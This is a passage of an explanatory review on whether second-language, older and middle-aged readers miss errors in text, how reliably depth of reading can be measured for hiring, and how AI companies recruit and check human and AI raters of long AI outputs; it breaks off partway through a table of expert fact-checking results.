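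They describe two other studies that found no second-language disadvantage. In 2015, Geipel and colleagues gave the Moses task to Italian speakers with very good German, who missed anomalies at a similar rate in both languages. In a 2022 master's thesis, Bautista Martin found no difference in people who had grown up with both Spanish and Catalan and knew them about equally well. The word-knowledge account would predict that result, but it is little evidence about people who learned a language later.

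Proficiency cannot easily explain why the results differ, because the Dutch speakers in Dhaene and colleagues' study and the Italian speakers in Geipel and colleagues' study were all highly proficient. Second-language readers may have a modest disadvantage that small studies detect only some of the time, or the disadvantage may depend on the task. Either way, these experiments do not justify assuming that a proficient second-language reader will miss more errors of this kind.

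Purpuri and colleagues asked people to judge statements in a first or second language, including some that confused basic categories, such as living and lifeless things. Reading in a second language made no general difference, but people with lower proficiency accepted more of the confused statements. This result needs careful interpretation, because they may have misunderstood the statements rather than failed to notice that something was wrong.

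Technology Networks' *Bilinguals Are Better at Detecting Grammatical Illusions* reports a study of 276 people, half of whom spoke only Greek and half of whom also spoke a Germanic language. The bilinguals detected 56% of sentences that seem grammatical but make no sense, compared with 39% for the others, and took longer over them. The study compared people who know one language with people who know two, so it does not show that anyone reads better in their second language.

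### Changed words and proofreading

Second-language readers may remember exact wording better than native readers do. Adult native speakers tend to remember the gist of a text and forget its wording. Language learners have more reason to notice the wording, because that is how they learn the language's patterns. *Nonnative readers are more sensitive to changes in surface linguistic information* tested this idea and found an advantage for non-native readers.

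In 2025, Bordag, Opitz and Berulava followed up the same distinction in *Asymmetry in the retention of content and surface linguistic information during reading*. They tracked the eye movements of native and non-native readers of German as they read stories. The readers then looked at pictures and read sentences that tested their memory of the content and of the grammatical form, such as whether a sentence had been active or passive. The two groups again differed in what they retained.

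Better memory for form would help readers notice some changes to a text, but not necessarily the ones that matter to a rater. Turning "The doctor examined the patient" into "The patient was examined by the doctor" changes the form but not the meaning. Replacing "more" with "fewer" in the painkiller dose barely changes the form but reverses the advice.

People may even remember individual words less well in a second language. In *Reduced false memory effects for predictable words in L2 speakers of German*, people read sentences and later tried to recognise words from them. Second-language readers recognised fewer of the words they had read, which the researchers attribute to weaker knowledge of the words. But they were less likely to falsely remember words that the context made likely but that never appeared. Weaker word knowledge could explain this too, because readers who predict a word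 less strongly are less likely to falsely remember it. A second-language rater might therefore remember less of a leaflet's wording but be less likely to misremember its dose limit as the usual one.

The evidence on proofreading is thinner still, since Shafto did not compare native and second-language readers. Foote made that comparison in 2011, using grammatical errors in Spanish. Both groups slowed down at agreement errors, even when other words separated the two that should have agreed, and second-language readers' spans did not predict how much they slowed. But readers can detect a wrong adjective ending from the grammar of a single sentence, which they could not do with the reversed meanings in Shafto's passages.

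## Do older readers miss more? The evidence by task

Older native speakers are better than second-language readers for testing what causes shallow reading because, on average, they have less working memory than younger adults but know more words. Second-language readers usually know fewer words and also have less memory to spare while they read, so their mistakes rarely show which of the two matters. Older readers should miss more errors than younger adults if limited memory causes shallow reading, and fewer if precise word knowledge prevents it. If shallow reading mostly depends on effort, older readers should keep up when they have time to compensate and fall behind mainly when time is short or the task is demanding.

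Younger and older adults can also get equal scores even when age has changed their abilities, because a larger vocabulary could make up for slower processing. Salthouse (1993), in *Speed and Knowledge as Determinants of Adult Age Differences in Verbal Tasks*, studied eight simple verbal tasks in younger and older adults. Performance on every task was related both to how fast people processed information and to how many words they knew.

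In the garden-path experiments by Christianson and colleagues, older adults did worse on some questions but not on others. The results for missed errors are also mixed.

### Anomalies that fit the story

Hannon, Daneman and Burton (2006), in *Are There Age-Related Differences in Shallow Semantic Processing of Text?*, tracked the eye movements of younger and older adults reading stories modelled on the one about burying the survivors. One was about Amanda and her "tranquillizing sedatives" or "tranquillizing stimulants". The two age groups noticed the anomalies equally often, according to a summary in Price's (2008) doctoral thesis, *The Use of Focus Cues in Healthy Ageing*.

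Older and younger adults did differ in their eye movements. Among people who noticed the easier anomaly, "tranquillizing sedatives", older adults seemed to notice it sooner. Older adults also spent more of their reading looking back at "tranquillizing stimulants" than at a phrase that made sense. Hannon and colleagues concluded that older adults put more resources into detecting anomalies and recovering from them. That fits the effort account, in which older readers can match younger ones by working harder. But the experiment used only four stories, so each person had very few anomalies to find, and it could easily have missed a modest age difference.

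Results are mixed on whether older adults miss more statements that contradict general knowledge. Shafto cites a 2012 study by Umanath and Marsh that found no age difference in detecting them, and a 2014 study by Umanath, Dolan and Marsh in which older adults detected fewer. In the 2012 study, older adults were also less likely to repeat a text's errors when questioned later. Older readers may therefore miss a false statement without being misled by it, because they still remember the correct fact. As raters, though, they would still fail to report the error.

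### Changed words

Price tested how well 24 people aged 19 to 28 and 24 aged 65 to 81 detected changes in texts. They heard each three-sentence text twice, first in a man's voice and then in a woman's. Price played the texts aloud so that nobody could reread them.

In one text, people have just come back from a swim and Simon sits down on a chair. On the second hearing, the chair became either a seat, which is close in meaning, or a rock, which is not. Price also varied how much the sentence emphasised the chair:

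- **Emphasised:** "What Simon sat down on was the chair near the beach hut."
- **Neutral:** "Simon sat down on the chair near the beach hut."
- **Emphasis elsewhere:** "It was Simon who sat down on the chair near the beach hut."

Both age groups caught more changes when the new word was distant in meaning. They also caught the most changes to emphasised words and the fewest when the emphasis was elsewhere. Age made no significant difference averaged over all the texts (p = .65), but older adults benefited more from emphasis. They did at least as well as younger adults on emphasised words but caught fewer changes in the other two versions.

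That deficit is less certain than Price suggests. Researchers usually analyse such data twice, to check that a result would hold for other people and for other texts. The difference was clear across people (p = .002). Across texts, Price reports p = .047, but the F value printed beside it (3.46) corresponds to a p-value of about .07.

Older adults reported 97 changes that had not happened and younger adults reported 92, about four per person in each group. The two groups were therefore similarly willing to report a change.

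In another experiment, Price had 28 people aged 18 to 31 and 28 aged 61 to 86 read similar texts on a screen. After every 12 texts, they saw single words and said whether each had appeared.

| Words correctly recognised | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasised | 81% | 87% |
| Neutral | 70% | 76% |
| Emphasis elsewhere | 61% | 56% |

Again there was no overall age difference. Moving the emphasis elsewhere lowered recognition by about 19 percentage points in the older group, compared with 9 in the younger. Older adults did not do worse on neutral words this time, so the only weakness found in both experiments was on words that the sentence de-emphasized. A wrong dose in an AI answer could easily be de-emphasized in this way, for example in a sentence mainly about who recommended the drug.

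The older adults in both experiments scored higher on a test of pronouncing irregularly spelled words, which Price used to estimate IQ. Better knowledge of words may have made up for some loss of memory, as Salthouse's results would suggest.

### Proofreading

The clearest age difference comes from Shafto's proofreading experiment, which compared 24 people aged 18 to 24 with 24 aged 64 to 79. In the passages with unmarked errors, younger adults found and corrected 66% of the errors and older adults 53%. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 21 percentage points. Scores varied enough within each group that an older adult picked at random would beat a younger one about one time in four.

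In these four passages, older adults found and corrected about as many spelling errors as younger adults did, but fewer errors of grammar and meaning. The age difference was clear in the two passages from psychology textbooks (p < .001) and borderline in the two stories (p = .08).

Shafto measured noticing and correcting separately, because older adults might have seen the errors but been unable to think of the right correction. Across both age groups, people missed 39% of unmarked errors but wrongly corrected only 7% of those marked in bold italics, so noticing was much harder than correcting. Older adults did worse at both, but they missed more errors than younger adults only in grammar and meaning, which are the errors a rater most needs to catch.

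Lack of time probably doesn't explain why older adults found fewer errors. Participants had seven minutes for each passage and could reread as much as they liked, while students in an earlier study using the same kind of text had a minute and a half. If older adults can make up for a weaker memory by taking longer, seven minutes should have been enough.

Vocabulary cannot explain the difference either, since older adults averaged 21 out of 25 on the vocabulary test and younger adults averaged 17. Among people of similar age, those with larger vocabularies corrected more errors (a correlation of .46), so the older group should have had an advantage. When Shafto adjusted for vocabulary, the age difference grew and became clear in the stories too. Older adults' larger vocabularies seem to have partly made up for whatever else had changed.

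The adjusted comparison needs some care because it matches older adults with younger ones who have the same vocabulary. Those older adults know relatively few words for their age and may be unusual in other ways. The unadjusted gap of 13 points is more relevant to an employer, because an older applicant brings a larger vocabulary to the job along with any disadvantages of age.

The younger group also had advantages unrelated to age. Most were probably Oxford undergraduates, and they wrote for more than three hours a day, compared with about one hour for the older group. Time spent writing did not predict proofreading scores, but some of the students may have been studying psychology, which would have made the textbook passages easier. Shafto suggests that older adults had less attention to spare for the harder errors but did not measure attention.

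Hayley Barton (2022) recorded eye movements in *Sensitivity to linguistic difficulty during reading* and also found that readers over 65 detected some grammatical errors less often than readers aged 18 to 30. Differences in how often they skipped words did not explain the result.

Choi, Lowder and colleagues (2017) found that their older readers looked at words for longer than younger readers did, but skipped words and looked back about as often. This differs from what the "risky reading" account predicts. According to that account, older readers see and process words more slowly, so they guess more from context, skip more words and go back when a guess fails.

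### Contradictions between sentences

Two sentences in an answer can contradict each other even when each looks reasonable, so a reader has to remember the earlier one to catch the contradiction. In *Young and Old Adults' Ability to Use Different Standards to Evaluate Understanding* (Zabrucky, Moore and Schultz, 1993), younger and older adults, with average ages of about 23 and 71, read texts containing nonsense words, statements that conflicted with general knowledge, or pairs of separated sentences that contradicted each other. The two groups did equally well on the nonsense words and false statements, but the older adults were worse at finding the contradictions.

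A second experiment varied how much text separated the contradictory sentences. Older adults did worse when the sentences were separated, but younger adults did not. The capacity theory predicts this, since the facts and the contradiction stay the same and only the demand on memory changes.

Later studies gave conflicting results. *Metacognitive Comprehension Monitoring* (Tibken, Richter and Wannagat, 2023) lists several by Zabrucky's group. Two with 20 people in each age group found no difference between the groups, but one with 80 in each did. The larger study, reported in *Metacomprehension Across the Lifespan* (Zabrucky, Moore and Agler, 2012), also compared people who had attended some college with people who had only finished high school. Both age and education affected how many contradictions people reported.

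Tibken and colleagues then tested 101 people aged 18 to 29 and 108 aged 60 to 75, all with native-level German. Participants were told to expect inconsistencies, then read nine explanatory texts of just under 100 words each. Six of the texts contained a single word that contradicted the rest of the text. For example, instructions for folding a piece of paper described it as seeming to get larger, when the rest of the text implied that it would seem smaller. Participants saw each text one sentence at a time, then said whether it was inconsistent.

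Younger adults found an average of 3.41 of the six inconsistencies (57%), and older adults found 2.86 (48%). Relative to the variation within each group, this difference is much smaller than Shafto's. Ignoring ties, an older adult picked at random would do better than a younger one about 40% of the time.

If the true difference is about this size, it is unsurprising that the earlier studies disagree. An experiment would find a statistically significant difference only about 20% of the time with 20 people per group, and about 60% of the time with 80 per group.

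Tibken and colleagues could also account for the age difference statistically using three other tests. People repeated strings of digits, completed timed verbal analogies, and listened to lists of objects before recalling the three smallest. In the last test, they had to replace an object in memory whenever they heard a smaller one, and their performance predicted how many inconsistencies they found. Performance on a similar test using the positions of digits in a list did not predict this, even after correcting for the test's lower reliability.

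These results support a role for memory, though perhaps a narrower one than in the capacity theory. Remembering the smallest objects requires people to think about what the words mean, so the memory test may partly measure how easily they can use their knowledge. The analogies test gave people seven minutes for 44 questions, so slower people would have scored lower. Because the study tested everyone only once, it cannot show that a decline in these abilities caused older adults to miss more.

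### Misread sentences

Missing an error is different from misunderstanding a sentence. In *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, Cutter, Paterson and Filik tested whether older adults more often misunderstand sentences with an unusual word order. They recruited 60 people in their early twenties and 60 aged 65 to 88, nearly all through Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

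Participants read sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant" a few words at a time. A reader who relies on plausibility might decide that the king had executed the peasant. A reader who did so should have no trouble if the next sentence says that the king rode back to his castle, but more trouble if it says that the peasant rode home.

Cutter and colleagues compared reading times after these sentences and after simpler versions, such as "It was the peasant that executed the king". In both cases, people slowed down by about the same amount towards the end of the sentence about the king riding home, so they had apparently understood that he was dead. The data favoured no misreading effect by about 23 to 1, and no age difference in that effect by about 13 to 1. Older adults spent nearly 50% longer on the critical words than younger adults, but showed no more sign of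 misunderstanding.

This is stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result would be. Still, nobody had to answer a question about the king. In a 2003 study by Ferreira, people correctly said who did what about 96% of the time for sentences in the usual order, but only about 72% of the time for implausible sentences in an unusual order. Many of those errors may have arisen when people tried to recall the sentence. If older adults remember wording less well, they could understand a sentence while reading it and still answer wrongly afterwards.

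Age may also affect the kind of mistake people make. In a 2016 experiment by Malyutina and den Ouden, 25 younger and 15 older adults matched sentences, including garden paths, to pictures. Older adults' choices suggested that they relied more on plausibility and were more willing to accept their first interpretation. Younger adults tended to combine the two interpretations into one scene, even when the grammar did not allow it. The finding is tentative because the study had only 15 older adults, but it is a reason to look at which errors people make as well as how many.

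### Explaining the differences between tasks

The next table sets the results for missed errors beside what a reader has to compare to find each kind.

| Kind of error | What the reader compares | Older adults' performance |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | A word and its usual spelling | About the same |
| False statement | The text and general knowledge | About the same in two studies, worse in one |
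| Anomaly that fits the story | The meaning of a phrase and the situation | About the same |
| Grammatical error | Words in the same sentence | Worse |
| Reversed meaning | A word and the passage's argument | Worse |
| Contradiction | Two parts of a text | Worse in the larger studies |
| Changed word | The text and a memory of it | Worse only without emphasis |

Older adults' weaker memory for what a text said explains several of these results. The review *Aging, Memory, and Comprehension* reports that older adults generally do worse than younger adults when they need to remember the information they read, but understand the overall situation as well or better. Readers can catch a false statement if they know the facts, but to find a contradiction between two sentences, they must remember one when they read the other. Weaker memory would also explain why the distance between contradictory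 sentences mattered to older adults.

The findings on grammatical errors fit this less well. One of Shafto's passages contained the error "plaster itself on the mountain", with snow as the subject, and a reader needs to remember only a few words to notice it. Yet the age difference was at least as clear for grammar as for meaning. Looking for three kinds of error at once may have been demanding in itself, as the effort account would predict, or the students may have had more recent practice at correcting prose.

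Word knowledge alone doesn't explain the results well, because older adults were not clearly ahead on any of these tasks. But in both age groups, people with larger vocabularies tended to proofread better, so word knowledge may be offsetting part of the decline with age. It is less clear that older readers miss errors because they rely too much on context. Kirkden, White and colleagues (2025) note that eye-movement studies find larger effects of context in older readers, while studies of brain activity find smaller or later ones.

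The table may also exaggerate how much the task matters, because different people did the different tasks and most of the studies were small. Older adults could have the same modest disadvantage with anomalies as with contradictions, but a test with four stories might not be enough to detect it. The contrast between misspellings and errors of grammar or meaning is more reliable, because Shafto tested the same people on all three kinds of error and the age difference varied significantly between them.

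### Students, retired people and everyone in between

Nearly all these experiments compare people in their late teens and twenties with people over 60, and most use students for the younger group. Students regularly read demanding prose and take tests. The older volunteers had different schooling, and many had probably not taken a test for decades. A study that tests both groups once cannot separate these differences from the effects of ageing.

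Matching the groups on education does not fully solve the problem, because the same qualification can mean different things in different generations. In Tibken and colleagues' study, 91% of the younger adults and 52% of the older ones had the leaving certificate from Germany's academic secondary schools, compared with 40% and 15% of their age groups nationally. The older sample was therefore less educated than the younger one, but more unusual for its generation. This could make the measured age difference too large or too small.

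Many raters will be between 30 and 60, but none of the experiments on missed errors described here included a separate group of that age. Shafto's study found a 13-point difference between groups with average ages of about 20 and 71. If performance fell steadily with age, a 45-year-old would score about 6 points below a 20-year-old. If it stayed level until 60 and then fell, the two would score the same, and a 45-year-old whose vocabulary had kept growing might even score higher. We can't tell from these data which of these is true.

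Research on related abilities gives some reason to doubt a steady decline with age. Sommers (2015), in *Listening comprehension in middle-aged adults*, reports that people aged 40 to 60 understand speech about as well as younger adults, despite significant declines in hearing and in other mental abilities. But raters read rather than listen, so eyesight may matter more for them. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues included readers aged 41 to 51 in a study of faint text because the senses begin to decline early in middle age, but they recorded eye movements and did not test whether people missed errors.

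Two other studies covered a continuous range of ages. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* included people from 18 to 85, but it measured reading speed. Steen-Baker, Ng and colleagues (2017) recorded the eye movements of people aged 18 to 64 whose reading skill varied widely. Among less skilled readers, older people looked longer than younger ones at the last word of a sentence when they first reached it, but among more skilled readers, older people looked at it for less time. Averaging each age group would have hidden these opposite trends, and samples of students and well-educated retired people would have included few of the less skilled readers.

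## Can one person's depth of reading be measured reliably?

An employer has to judge applicants individually, so a screening test is useful only if it ranks the same people in much the same order each time they take it. Psychologists call this reliability. They usually express it as a number from 0, when scores are pure chance, to 1, when the ranking never changes, and often treat .7 as the lowest acceptable figure. Most experiments on shallow reading aim to measure what readers do on average, and an experiment can do that well but still rank individuals badly.

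### Strong averages and weak rankings

James (2017), in *Individual Differences in Syntactic Processing During Reading*, imagines that every reader takes exactly 300 milliseconds longer over a complicated sentence than over a simple one. Any experiment would find this effect, but no test of memory or vocabulary could predict who slows down more, because everyone slows down equally. The measured slowdown would still vary a little between people because their attention wanders, but someone with a large slowdown on Monday would be no more likely than anyone else to have one on Tuesday.

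Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give a formula for this:

Reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Error variance comes from random ups and downs in each person's scores, and variance between sessions comes from changes that affect everyone, such as practice. A test can have low reliability because it is imprecise or because the people taking it hardly differ. Small differences between people help an experimenter who wants a clear average, but they make it harder to rank those people reliably.

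Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known attention and reaction tests twice, three weeks apart. Other laboratories easily reproduce the effects of all seven tests, but the reliability of the main scores ranged from 0 to .82, and most were low. The students also filled in a questionnaire designed to measure differences in impulsiveness. Its scales had reliabilities of .70 to .91, so these students could give consistent results on a suitable test.

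In one of the tests, students indicated which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. In the first group of students, response time with matching arrows had a reliability of .74, but the extra time they needed for conflicting arrows had a reliability of only .40. The extra time was measured more precisely, with a typical error of 15 milliseconds compared with 24, but it was less reliable because the students differed by only about 12 milliseconds in their true extra time, compared with about 40 in their response time.

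The difference between two scores is often unreliable, because subtraction removes much of the real variation between people but keeps the errors from both scores. If two scores vary equally, have the same reliability *r* and correlate at *c*, the reliability of their difference is (*r* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). For two scores with a reliability of .8 that correlate at .7, the difference has a reliability of only .33. A garden-path effect is this kind of difference, because researchers compare each person's performance on garden-path sentences with their performance on similar sentences that do not mislead.

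### Garden-path effects

Cunnings and Fujita (2021), in *Quantifying individual differences in native and non-native sentence processing*, tested whether garden-path effects can be used to rank readers. In an online experiment, 64 native English speakers and 64 second-language readers, mostly intermediate to advanced, read 24 sentences one word at a time. Half were garden-path sentences such as "Ken washed the dog and the cat in the garden played with a ball", which can at first seem to say that Ken washed the cat. The other half used "while" instead of "and", which prevents this misreading. After each sentence, participants answered a question such as "Did Ken wash the cat?"

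The average effects were clear. Native speakers wrongly said yes 43% of the time after garden paths and 20% of the time after the other sentences. Second-language readers did so 50% and 13% of the time, but the difference between the groups after garden paths was not significant. Both groups also slowed down at "played".

Cunnings and Fujita measured reliability by randomly splitting the sentences into two halves, scoring everyone on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. They did this 100 times and averaged the correlations. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so the last column of the table gives an estimate of the full test's reliability, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*), where *h* is the correlation between halves.

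| Score | Correlation between halves | Estimate for full test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reading speed | .92 | .96 |
| Overall accuracy | .76–.77 | .87 |
| Garden-path effect on answers | .41–.42 | .58–.59 |
| Garden-path effect on reading time | .17–.19 | .29–.32 |
| English proficiency test (second-language readers) | .81 | .89 |

The answers ranked people more reliably than the reading times did, but even the full test's reliability was below .7. If extra sentences worked as well as the first 24, reaching a reliability of .8 would take about 70 sentences for answers and about 220 for reading times. Later sentences would probably work less well, because people speed up during these experiments and their garden-path effects shrink.

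Overall accuracy was much more reliable, and an employer may care more about someone's total mistakes than about the difference between two kinds of sentence. But the correct answer to all 24 questions was "no". Someone who tends to say "yes" when unsure would get a consistently low score whether or not they had misread anything, so a reliable score could reflect that tendency rather than depth of reading.

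James and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in 133 adults, most of them students. Reading speed on one half of the sentences correlated at about .95 with speed on the other half. The extra time people took over difficult grammar correlated at .24 or lower between halves. The participants also took 16 tests of language experience, memory and other abilities. None of these abilities predicted who slowed down most for difficult grammar, although people with more language experience answered more questions correctly overall.

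People's answers were more stable for ambiguous sentences such as "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly embarrassed", in which either woman could have done the scratching. According to Cunnings and Fujita, the 2018 paper reports a split-half correlation of .68 for which woman people chose. Readers evidently differ in this preference, but neither choice is a mistake, so the preference would not identify careful raters.

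James could not tell whether difficult grammar slows all readers by about the same amount or whether the task was too imprecise to detect the differences. Pressing a key for every word is also unlike ordinary reading. Haller, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Replicate Me if You Can*, therefore had people read natural German texts in four sessions, two with eye tracking and two with key presses. Within each method, the extra time people spent on longer words was highly reliable from one session to the next. Reliability was only moderate for the effects of rare words and grammatical links between words, and low for unexpected words. The eye-tracking and key-press results also matched poorly on which readers the grammatical links slowed most.

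Eye movements can still give a reliable score for a broader ability. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) measures English proficiency from how second-language readers' eyes move through a passage. Scores from two halves of the material correlated at .93 on average, and the paper gives reliabilities of about .9 for standard English tests. Researchers can measure how well someone knows English much more reliably than how strongly one kind of sentence affects them.

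### Tests of missed errors

Anomaly detection and proofreading avoid the problem with subtraction, because the score can simply be the number of errors a person catches. But many experiments give each person very few errors to find, which leaves a lot to chance. Suppose readers truly catch an average of 50% of errors, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and all the errors are equally hard. The reliability of the test then depends on its length:

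| Errors in the test | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 4 | .28 |
| 6 | .37 |
| 12 | .54 |
| 24 | .70 |
| 48 | .83 |

The age comparison by Hannon and colleagues used four stories, and the one by Tibken and colleagues used six contradictions. Tests this short can still compare groups, because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whom to hire.

Shafto gave each person 48 unmarked errors to find and correct. She did not report the test's reliability, but her results allow a rough estimate. If everyone in an age group had been equally good, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points by chance. The actual standard deviations were 13 for younger adults and 14 for older adults. Chance therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance, which suggests a reliability of about .7. This estimate may be too high,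 because not everyone read the same passages and some passages may have been easier. It also doesn't account for a person's good and bad days, since everyone took the test only once.

### What measurement error hides

Unreliable scores also make real relationships look weaker. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

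Suppose memory span truly correlates at .5 with how badly garden-path sentences mislead people. If the span test has a reliability of .8 and the garden-path test .4, researchers would on average observe a correlation of .5 × √(.8 × .4), or about .28. Span would appear to account for 8% of the variation instead of 25%.

When a test is unreliable, a study needs many more people to detect its relationship with another test. Cunnings and Fujita cite estimates for two tests with a true correlation of .3. If one test has a reliability of .8 and the other .2, a study needs more than 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If both have a reliability of .8, it needs a little over 100. Most of the garden-path studies described earlier were smaller than that. Cooper, for example, tested 73 students and found that those with higher spans had no greater advantage on garden-path passages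 than on others. This is weak evidence against the capacity theory, because a study of that size could easily have missed a difference.

Researchers can also use Spearman's formula in reverse, to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error. When Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of stopping a response, the correlation rose from .52 to .90. But the correction enlarges every correlation, including those produced by chance, and it depends on uncertain estimates of reliability. Measurement error also does not explain every weak correlation. *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* reanalysed data from Hedge and colleagues with a model that separates random variation between trials from differences between people, and found evidence for no correlation between the arrow test and a test of naming the colour of printed words.

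Models of this kind sometimes give higher estimates of reliability. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports good to excellent reliability between sessions for almost all its tasks, although it had seemed poor under traditional calculations. That helps researchers who want to know whether two abilities are related. But an employer has to judge one applicant from that person's answers, and if there are only a few, even a good model will leave a lot of uncertainty about that person's ability.

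According to *Upfront design beats post hoc reliability fixes* (Dang and Xiao, 2026), reliability depends mainly on how many trials each person completes and how much each trial reveals. An error that everyone catches, or that everyone misses, doesn't show who reads more carefully, so adding more such errors to a test would not make it better at ranking people.

### What a test can gain

A reliable test helps an employer only if its scores predict how well people will do the job. Psychologists measure this predictive validity by the correlation between test scores and later performance. When an employer hires the highest scorers, the expected improvement is:

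Gain in performance = validity × average test score of those hired

Both the gain and the average test score are in standard deviations above the average applicant. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half of applicants score 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a validity of .45, hiring them improves average performance by 0.36 standard deviations.

| Applicants hired | Average test score | Gain with validity .45 | Gain with validity .2 |
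|---|---|---|---|
| Top 80% | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.79 | 0.35 |

In Shafto's groups, one standard deviation was 13 or 14 percentage points. If raters varied as much, a gain of 0.36 standard deviations would mean catching about 5 more errors in every 100, and a gain of 0.16 about 2 more. A company that collects thousands of judgments might find either gain worthwhile, particularly if the test is cheap. Hiring a smaller share of applicants increases the gain, but the company then has to test more people for each rater it hires.

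The test would still misjudge many individuals. With a validity of .45, about 65% of applicants who scored in the top half would be better raters than the typical applicant, but so would about 35% of the applicants the company rejected. With a validity of .2, the figures would be about 56% and 44%.

The validity of .45 is close to the correlation of .46 that Shafto found between vocabulary and proofreading among people of similar age. The study had only 48 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .20 to .66, and the gains in either column are possible. Shafto also tested both skills in the same session, and predicting the accuracy of someone's ratings months later would probably be harder.

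If the company's measure of rating accuracy is unreliable, the observed validity will understate how much the screening test improves true accuracy. For example, if that measure has a reliability of .6, an observed validity of .2 corresponds to about .26 for true accuracy. But if the screening test is unreliable, the company loses some of the benefit, because it has to choose people by the scores they actually get.

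### How far groups overlap

By the same reasoning, an average difference between groups reveals little about one applicant. Suppose scores in both of Shafto's age groups follow a bell curve, and we pick one person at random from each. The younger person will score 13 points higher on average (66% against 53%), and the standard deviation of the difference is √(13² + 14²), or about 19 points. The average gap is therefore only 0.68 standard deviations, so the older person will score at least as high as the younger one about 25% of the time.

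The study was small, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 14% to 40%. Some of the overlap comes from measurement error. If the test's reliability is about .7, the older person would come out ahead about one time in five on a perfectly reliable version.

Still, age group alone would have predicted people's scores about as well as vocabulary did, with a correlation of about .43. This is partly because the two groups were about 50 years apart, and age would probably predict less among applicants spread across the working years. Tibken and colleagues found a smaller difference in scores between age groups, which corresponds to a correlation of only about .18 even with groups similarly far apart in age.

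## How raters of long AI outputs are recruited, and what predicts their accuracy

Most readers in the experiments described so far were students or retired volunteers. AI companies recruit raters differently, and their criteria have changed as AI outputs have become longer and more technical.

### From contractors to specialists

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates marked texts that were toxic, violent, political or otherwise sensitive, and ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality. OpenAI selected candidates partly by how closely their judgments matched its researchers'. It also scored sample answers written by the candidates.

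Candidates who are scored on how well they match a researcher lose no points for missing a mistake that the researcher also missed. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that other developers used "super raters" to maintain the quality of the judgments.

Some academic studies screen people much more lightly. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), online workers wrote answers to 15 instructions, with three screening questions mixed in. The workers had to count the Rs in "strawberry", work out the pay for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, and explain how to cook a dish with eggs and tomatoes. Questions like these filter out people who aren't trying, but they are a poor test of who would notice a wrong dose halfway through a long answer.

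Companies now also want specialists. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, a profile of a recruitment company, reports that AI labs need thousands of experts to evaluate outputs and write preference data. The profile may overstate the demand because it comes from an investor's research page. But some outputs do require expertise to judge. *Feeding the machine* points out that it takes medical training to tell whether medical advice is good.

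Fast Company Middle East reports that freelance physicists, mathematicians, photographers and art critics write sample problems, solutions and grading rubrics as well as rating answers. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. An AI model can then use it to grade thousands of answers that the expert never reads.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims in long research reports written by AI. Each expert proposed six research questions in an area where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI models wrote a report on each question, and the expert chose the three they felt most confident about checking. Huang and colleagues told the experts they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

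This kind of checking is slow. The project took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim over several rounds. Other projects allow much less time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports on 10 AI safety researchers who judged AI-written research proposals. They had 90 minutes to read, score and comment on 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

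### AI graders

AI models have taken over some rating altogether. *InsightPro* (2026) uses them to score AI-generated research ideas on qualities such as novelty, importance and soundness. To check the scores, three human experts rated 72 of the ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at .57 on average, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at .59.

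Replacing an expert with the model does not reduce agreement between judges, but two judges can agree because the same features of a text impress them both, including features unrelated to whether it is correct. The experts and the AI graders all agreed least on soundness, which is probably the quality that depends most on spotting mistakes.

AI models can also search for errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI systems on 100 errors planted in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so they found partly different errors. The study did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to nearly everything would have scored well. It also had no human reviewers for comparison.

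### How often experts miss errors

Huang and colleagues measured how often their experts were right by hiding 143 claims with known answers among the others. They made 120 of these false by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or crediting a finding to the wrong source. The other 23 were narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly.

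The experts' score of 60.8% is lower than the 84% they would have scored by rejecting every claim, since 120 of the 143 claims were false. They judged about 87 claims correctly. If they were right about all 23 true claims, they caught only 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. Even if they were wrong about all 23, which is unlikely, they caught 87, or 73%. So they accepted between about a quarter and a half of the false claims, assuming that the score depended only on whether they accepted or rejected each one. They also reported high confidence in their judgments.

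Not all of these misses were failures of reading. To check a claim, an expert might have to find and read several papers, and could understand the claim but still fail to find the paper that contradicts it. Each report also had about 40 claims to check, so some experts may have stopped searching too early.

The experts did much better when they could compare their verdicts with an AI system's. In three further rounds, they reviewed claims on which the AI disagreed with the current verdict, and changed the verdict if the AI's evidence was better. The AI systems became more capable from round to round.

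| Round | Correct on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
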